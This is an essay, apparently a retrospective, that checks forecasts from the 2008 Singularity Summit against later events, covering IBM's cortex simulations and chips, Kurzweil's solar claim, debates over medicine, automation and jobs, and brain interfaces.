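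The work won a Gordon Bell Prize, an award for high-performance computing, as Vu (2009) reported in *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner*. Four days later, Henry Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer to call it a hoax. Markram led the Blue Brain project in Lausanne, which was building a much more detailed model of a piece of rat brain. He wrote that IBM's model was "not even close to an ant's brain in complexity", as quoted in *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* (Burt, 2009). Markram argued that anyone with a big enough computer can simulate a billion interacting points, and that it was unethical to let the public believe IBM had simulated a cat's brain.

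IBM does not seem to have published a formal reply. Modha told journalists that IBM's model was "not a cat brain" but "a cat-SCALE simulation", according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009). IBM stood by the work and gave the paper an internal best-paper award in 2010.

Markram was right that the model was nothing like a cat, though Modha had said so too. Markram was less convincing when he dismissed the computing. Ben Chandler, a doctoral student at Boston University, told IEEE Spectrum that he doubted other brain simulators could handle a machine of that size, and was impressed that C2 had spread the work across it almost evenly. Chandler had no obvious reason to flatter IBM, because his university worked for two of IBM's competitors in SyNAPSE.

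The two men also disagreed about how much biology a model needs. The neuroscientist Jim Olds pointed out that there was no theory of which part of the brain a model must reproduce to get cognition. It might be whole neurons or the much smaller channels in their membranes. Markram was no more cautious than Modha about dates. In a 2009 lecture, he too promised a simulated human brain within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*.

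### From simulated brains to chips

IBM simulated a human number of synapses in 2012, six years ahead of the forecast, but far slower than real time. Wong, Preissl and colleagues (2012), in *10^14*, used the Sequoia supercomputer to simulate 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses. The simulation ran 1,542 times slower than real time, so half a second of activity took about 13 minutes. They stated that it was not a biologically realistic simulation of the human brain. They were testing the design of a chip, TrueNorth, whose "neurons" were engineering components with about 260 synapses each. The number of synapses in a human brain was also uncertain, and the two estimates they cited were 60 trillion and 240 trillion.

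The chip arrived in 2014. Modha announced in *TrueNorth's neurons to revolutionize system architecture* that it had a million neurons and used only 70 milliwatts. In 2009 he had described a future chip with a million neurons and 10 billion synapses. TrueNorth had that many neurons, but at about 260 synapses per neuron it had roughly 260 million synapses, fewer by a factor of nearly 40. By 2019 IBM had joined 64 of the chips into what Modha (2019) called the largest neurosynaptic computer ever built. It had 64 million neurons, slightly more than the rat-scale model. Modha had once set 2019 as the year for a human-scale simulation.

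IBM's next chip, NorthPole, resembles the brain less than its predecessor did. It runs neural networks that are already trained, and in 2025 a system of 288 NorthPole cards ran ordinary language models using 30 kilowatts of power. "We are driven not so much by neuroscience," Modha (2026) quotes himself as saying of this work, "but more by the intrinsic mathematical potential of the architecture."

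Modha left IBM in July 2026. In a retrospective that month on the same blog as *False Positives and False Negatives* (2026), he listed three working chips and more than $225 million in government funding since 2008. The project achieved one of its original aims, efficient hardware for AI, but did not find the principles of thought in a simulated cortex. The language models its hardware now runs were built by training on text.

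### The largest simulations by 2026

Other groups have since simulated as many neurons as a human brain has. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes two of the leading efforts, a "Digital Brain" that ran on 14,012 graphics processors and a model of a mouse's whole cortex on Fugaku. They look quite different beside IBM's runs:

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, rat-scale (2007) | 55 million | 442 billion | 8,000 |
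| IBM, cat-scale (2009) | 1.62 billion | 8.61 trillion | 5,300 |
| IBM on Sequoia (2012) | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 260 |
| Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | 2,900 |
| Human cortex, on Modha's 2007 assumptions | 22 billion | 176 trillion | 8,000 |

The two models with at least as many neurons as a human brain gave each neuron far fewer connections than Modha assumed a real neuron has. The mouse model is much smaller because its neurons are biophysical, closer to the kind Markram wanted. It has a sixth as many neurons as IBM's rat-scale model but ran at an estimated 7.3 petaflops, about 80 times the speed of the whole Blue Gene/L. *CerebroSim* presents a simulator for whole brains at a scale of 100 trillion synapses, which is within the range of estimates for the human brain.

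Computers fast enough for Modha's 2009 estimate are no longer rare. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *JUPITER Remains Among the Five Fastest Supercomputers* describes the centre's own machine as one of several in the exascale class. The data needed to simulate a brain are still missing. In November 2026, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* reported on a plan to train a model of the human brain on measurements that scientists have not yet made and expect to take five years to collect.

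## The other talks, the objections and the press coverage

Vinge, Rattner and Modha all relied on hardware continuing to improve exponentially. John Horgan, a science journalist, told the summit that many fields don't improve this way. Wood noted five examples in which Horgan said progress had been flat: nuclear fusion, ending infectious diseases, Richard Nixon's "war on cancer", gene therapy and the treatment of mental illness.

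Ray Kurzweil agreed that not every technology progresses exponentially, but replied that those that become information sciences do, and that medicine is becoming one. Four of Horgan's five examples are medical, so most of the dispute depends on whether Kurzweil is right about medicine. Wood had sometimes thought that Kurzweil overstated his case, but found him clear and restrained this time. The graphs in Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* tended to stop around 2002, and he had updated them to 2007.

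Kurzweil's reply works only if we can recognise an information technology before seeing its growth curve. Otherwise he could say that any stagnant field hasn't become an information technology yet, and no example of Horgan's would count against him.

### Solar power as a test

Kurzweil made one checkable forecast, which was about solar energy. According to the Singularity Hub rundown that The Daily Grail copied in *Singularity Summit 2008*, he called solar energy an information technology and said its production had doubled every year for 20 years. He said it was eight doublings, or about ten years, from meeting nearly all of the world's energy needs.

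These figures are inconsistent. Eight yearly doublings take eight years, and twenty multiply output about a million times. The world generated roughly 12 terawatt-hours (TWh) of solar electricity in 2008, so in 1988 it would have generated about 11 megawatt-hours, one American household's yearly use. Kurzweil had given a slower rate in a television interview that July. According to the notes on it in *Ray Kurzweil predictions*, he said that solar production doubles every two years and that the world would switch entirely to renewable fuels within 20 years. Either he changed his figures for the summit or somebody in the audience misheard them.

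| Year | Solar electricity | Compared with 2008 | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | about 12 TWh | 1 | 0.06% |
| 2018 | about 570 TWh | 48 times | 2% |
| 2024 | about 2,100 TWh | 175 times | 7% |

Solar output did grow exponentially, doubling about every 26 months between 2008 and 2024, close to the rate Kurzweil gave on television. But ten years after the summit, solar power supplied only about 2% of the world's electricity, and electricity is about a fifth of the energy people use.

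The bigger mistake was the starting point. Starting from 12 TWh, solar needed about 11 doublings to match the world's electricity use in 2008, and about 13 to match its total energy use. Eight doublings would bring solar to about 3,070 TWh, a tenth of the electricity generated in 2024.

Kurzweil still deserves some credit, because few energy forecasters in 2008 expected solar output to grow nearly fiftyfold in a decade. But that growth does not clearly support his answer to Horgan. Solar panels deliver energy, not information, and they became cheap largely because factories made more of them. If that were enough to make them an information technology, almost any mass-produced good would be one too.

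### Is medicine an information science?

*Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008), published four months before the summit, attacked the extension of Moore's law to medicine. Nordmann, a philosopher of science at Darmstadt, argued that the law had held partly because chip makers adopted it as their plan and spent huge sums to meet it. Medicine has no such plan, he argued, and applying the same curve to it "extrapolates an extrapolation".

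His example was the "lab on a chip", which takes many more measurements from a drop of blood than older tests do. He wrote that nobody will be able to do much with the extra data without advances in biology and physiology, and that doctors already have more data than they can put to good use.

Nordmann also doubted that technology was accelerating. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived to see electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and most vaccines, and he thought his own lifetime had brought much less change. This argument is weaker, because it depends on which inventions one counts and how one weighs them.

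At the summit, Esther Dyson, an investor and a director of the genetic testing company 23andMe, made a point close to Nordmann's about data. Wood recalled her comparing our understanding of the genome to knowing 90 words of Russian, which is enough for a few situations but no more. She also mentioned that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had learned from a 23andMe test that he was predisposed to Parkinson's disease, although doctors had no cure for it.

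The cost of reading a human genome has since fallen from hundreds of thousands of dollars to under a thousand, faster than Moore's law, so Kurzweil has been right about the data so far. Treatments have improved far more slowly, and Horgan has so far been mostly right about cures. Gene therapy is no longer stalled, since regulators have approved several treatments, including one for sickle-cell disease in 2023. But *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that Kurzweil made a much bolder forecast in 2009, that technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty by 2024, which it cannot do.

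### Religion, brains and the engineers' magazine

Horgan also criticised the singularity's advocates for "rhetoric that is more appropriate to religion than science". He feared that they would damage the standing of science when it needed public support. The Daily Grail's writer, though fascinated by the subject, also thought that it had a "rapture-like religious effect" on some people and clouded their thinking. That is a good reason to check the believers' calculations, but it doesn't make their forecast false.

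Horgan had made a stronger argument in June, in IEEE Spectrum's special report on the singularity. He started from a common estimate that the brain performs 10 quadrillion operations a second, based on a quadrillion synapses each handling ten signals a second. He expected supercomputers to pass that speed within a decade, and they did in 2011.

He objected that nobody knew the brain's software. Neuroscientists disagreed about whether neurons carry information in how often they fire, in the exact timing of their signals or in many neurons firing together. One of the scientists he cited, Steven Rose, suspected that genes and hormones also take part in the computation, in which case the brain's real power could be many orders of magnitude greater.

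This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy a brain, as Modha's forecast required, but a much smaller one for AI that learns from examples.

Much of the special report was about consciousness, although the singularity as Vinge defined it requires only intelligence. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi thought that people would eventually build a conscious machine. In their theory, consciousness depends on how much information a system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate separately. A camera's sensor can record a huge number of patterns, but each of its light detectors works alone, so the sensor isn't conscious.

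They suggested testing a machine by showing it a picture and asking for a short description of what matters in it. No program came close in 2008. Ordinary AI systems can now do it, but this is little evidence either way about whether they are conscious, because we can't judge from a good description how tightly integrated a system is.

### What believers would do with their money

James Miller, an economist at Smith College, discussed how people would behave if they merely expected a singularity. According to Wood, Miller thought that people who expected near-paradise and much longer lives within 20 or 30 years would take more care to stay alive until then. He thought they would also avoid long-term investments and skip lengthy training, such as learning a foreign language, that technology might soon make pointless.

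Miller also expected a boom in cryonics, which means preserving dead bodies at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them. If revival is only decades away, customers don't have to trust their descendants to look after them for hundreds of years.

*Expectation of Machine Intelligence Could Change Social Behavior, Says Economist* (2008), the Kurzweil Library's summary of a *Wired* report, adds that believers would save less for retirement, which would raise interest rates. Believers would also pay more for safer cars and for machines that make construction work less dangerous.

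Economists have a standard formula linking interest rates to expected growth, r = ρ + θg. Here r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their spending, and θ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value to them as they get richer. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, expected growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%. If people come to expect growth of 20%, the rate rises to 21%, because hardly anyone wants to save when they expect to be rich anyway. People who expected a catastrophe would also see little point in saving, so we could not tell from a high interest rate alone which future investors expected.

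*Economics Of The Singularity*, by the economist Robin Hanson in IEEE Spectrum, defends the idea of such growth by comparing the singularity with the start of farming. Before farming, the human population doubled about every quarter of a million years. Farming populations doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. If the growth of a world economy that doubles every 15 years sped up by as much, it would double about every three weeks. But there have been very few such transitions, and the next one need not resemble the last.

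### Marshall Brain's missing jobs

Marshall Brain's talk about unemployment annoyed people most. Brain, the founder of the website HowStuffWorks, predicted that robots would take 50 million jobs. Wood's list of the workers at risk included waitresses at McDonald's, shop assistants, drivers, construction workers and teachers. Brain wanted governments to prepare, for example by shortening the working week and paying unemployment benefits for longer.

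IEET's *The Implications Of An Increasingly Automated Economy* describes outrage from free-market libertarians in the audience. By its account, they were content to imagine superhuman robots creating a utopia or wiping out humanity, but not causing unemployment that might call for redistribution. Brain was a fellow of IEET, so this account comes from a sympathetic source, but Hughes (2008), in *Libertopian Doublethink on the Singularity*, quotes several of the critics directly.

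One of them, Kevin Dick, applied the same objection to Vinge, who had told Pisani that fewer jobs would suit humans as they handed more of their thinking to machines. Dick called this "glaringly erroneous", saying that economic history contradicts it. Another, Patri Friedman, thought the principle of comparative advantage trivially refuted some of Brain's claims.

Suppose, for example, that a robot can write 100 reports or cook 100 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook ten meals. The robot is better at both, but it gives up one report for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a tenth of a report. Both therefore gain if the person cooks and trades meals for reports, so Friedman was right that people would still have something to sell.

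But the principle doesn't guarantee a living wage. The robot can cook the person's ten meals in six minutes, so nobody will pay more for an hour of the person's work than for six minutes of the robot's. If robots become cheap enough, that hour's wage won't buy the person dinner. Hughes replied more briefly, borrowing from the philosopher Anders Sandberg, that we do not trade with ants, and that AIs as far above us as we are above ants would trade with us only if they wanted something from us.

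So far, events have supported Brain's critics more than Brain. In *Robotic Nation*, he imagined automated checkouts and kiosks eliminating five million retail jobs in the fifteen years from 2001, but American shops employed slightly more people in 2016 than in 2001.

Hughes proposed his own test. If job growth after the financial crisis was as weak as it had been from 2002 to 2005, that would be a clue that investing in automation had become more profitable than investing in workers. The recovery was slow, and the United States did not regain its lost jobs until 2014. But by 2019 unemployment was at its lowest in fifty years, so the slow start was probably due more to the crisis than to automation. Neither result is much evidence about machines that can do nearly every job, which is the case the two sides were arguing about.

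### Robots, virtual dogs and links to the brain

Cynthia Breazeal, a roboticist at MIT, drew spontaneous applause with a video of her robot Leonardo. Leonardo worked out what people believed, including beliefs it could tell were false, and acted accordingly. Psychologists test children for this ability with a simple story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves the marble to a box. A child who says Sally will look in the basket understands that her belief differs from the facts. Most children can do this at around four. A robot has to track what each person has seen, as well as where things really are.

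Breazeal wanted this ability because her robots were meant to work with people as well as objects, unlike robots in car factories. Singularity Hub called the day's demonstrations of emotion and social ability "downright pitiful", probably referring to Leonardo. Leonardo could do something clever in a prepared scene and still be very far from a convincing companion.

Ben Goertzel, the Singularity Institute's director of research, presented OpenCog, an open-source project to build general intelligence in stages. The project would start by teaching virtual dogs to dance, continue with talking parrots and virtual babies, and eventually produce virtual scientists that read large numbers of academic papers for their users. At the previous summit, according to MIRI's list of recordings, Goertzel gave a talk called "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try". Those nine years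 ended in 2016. Software that reads scientific papers now exists, but its developers did not follow Goertzel's stages.

Neil Gershenfeld of MIT spoke about programmable matter, material that can change its form on instruction. He also presented a 20-year roadmap to a replicator, a machine that could make almost anything. The roadmap ends in 2028, and no such machine is close to being available.

Pete Estep, of the Innerspace Foundation, wanted two-way communication between the brain and external storage devices, to make learning faster and memory more reliable. He called himself agnostic about the singularity and said he could not judge whether one was feasible within 20 years. But he thought that it "might be near", and that this should free people from old rationalisations that death is desirable. He hoped for a singularity that combined AI with a link to the human brain, so that people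 would take part in it.

Nordmann had used the same technology as an example of careless extrapolation. People could send a computer 2 bits a minute through a brain interface in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. Enthusiasts concluded that these interfaces would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that users had to concentrate hard to send each bit, and that nobody knew how specific thoughts correspond to brain activity.

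The enthusiasts were closer than he expected. In 2023, two research teams in California reported that paralysed people with brain implants had produced 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary conversation. But the implants recorded the signals for moving the muscles used in speech, and researchers still cannot read thoughts from the brain or write new knowledge into it, as Estep's plan would require.

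Peter Diamandis spoke about the X Prize Foundation, which offers large prizes for technical breakthroughs, and announced that Singularity University would soon open. His view of wealth was nearly the opposite of Brain's. According to a reviewer whom Hughes quotes, he thought that concentrating money in a few hands makes philanthropy more efficient and encourages innovation.

The university opened in 2009 with a ten-week summer programme. The NZ Herald reported that Google and NASA planned to support it. It later became a company that sells courses to executives, and it has never been an accredited university.

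### How much the speakers said about danger

The organisers included "Risk" in the theme, and their press release in *Singularity Summit 2008* described the Institute as studying the "benefits and risks" of advanced AI, but none of the fifteen recordings on MIRI's page has a title about danger from AI. By contrast, Nick Bostrom spoke about existential risks in 2006, and Yudkowsky spoke about "The Challenge of Friendly AI" in 2007 and "giant risks" in 2009. He was also on the announced programme for 2008 but very probably did not speak.

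Titles are limited evidence because they don't show what speakers mentioned in passing. IEET's remark about robots wiping out humanity suggests that the idea was familiar to people at the summit, though probably no speaker devoted a talk to it. The risks attendees wrote about were mostly economic and social, such as lost jobs, concentrated wealth and the upheaval that might follow if millions of people began living as Miller described.

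People connected with the summit discussed the danger elsewhere that autumn. In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated online whether a single AI could improve itself quickly enough to overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, while Hanson expected progress to be spread across many projects. IEET (2008) announced a seminar on global catastrophic risks for 14 November in Mountain View, near San Jose.

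Miller later became far more worried than his summit talk suggests. Khan writes in *James Miller*, the introduction to a podcast interview, that Miller's 2012 book, *Singularity Rising*, drew on ideas he had presented in San Jose. In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, Miller (2023) put humanity's chance of surviving superintelligent AI at 10% to 40%.

### Would the idea go mainstream?

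The coverage varied with the writers' sympathies. Grossman's report for the *Guardian* was sceptical and quoted people who had not spoken at the summit, including the AI pioneer John McCarthy, the technologist Peter Cochrane and the primatologist Jane Goodall. Singularity Hub was enthusiastic about everything except the social robots. It also had an interest in the outcome, because its founder, Keith Kleiner, later became a founding member of Singularity University, which bought the site in 2012.

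Wood expected the singularity to enter mainstream discussion and stay there. He thought that "just a few years from now" people would reject a long-term business plan or political programme that did not cover it. Singularity Hub wrote that interest might explode within five years.

The idea did get more attention fairly soon. *Time* magazine put it on the cover in February 2011, with an article that covered the previous summer's summit. By May 2026, people inside the AI industry were using the word "singularity". In *Import AI 458*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published an Oxford lecture on how to deal with AI's success alongside a short story about what a good singularity might look like (Clark, 2026). Business plans took much longer to change, and although companies now routinely discuss AI in them, few include the section on the singularity that Wood expected.
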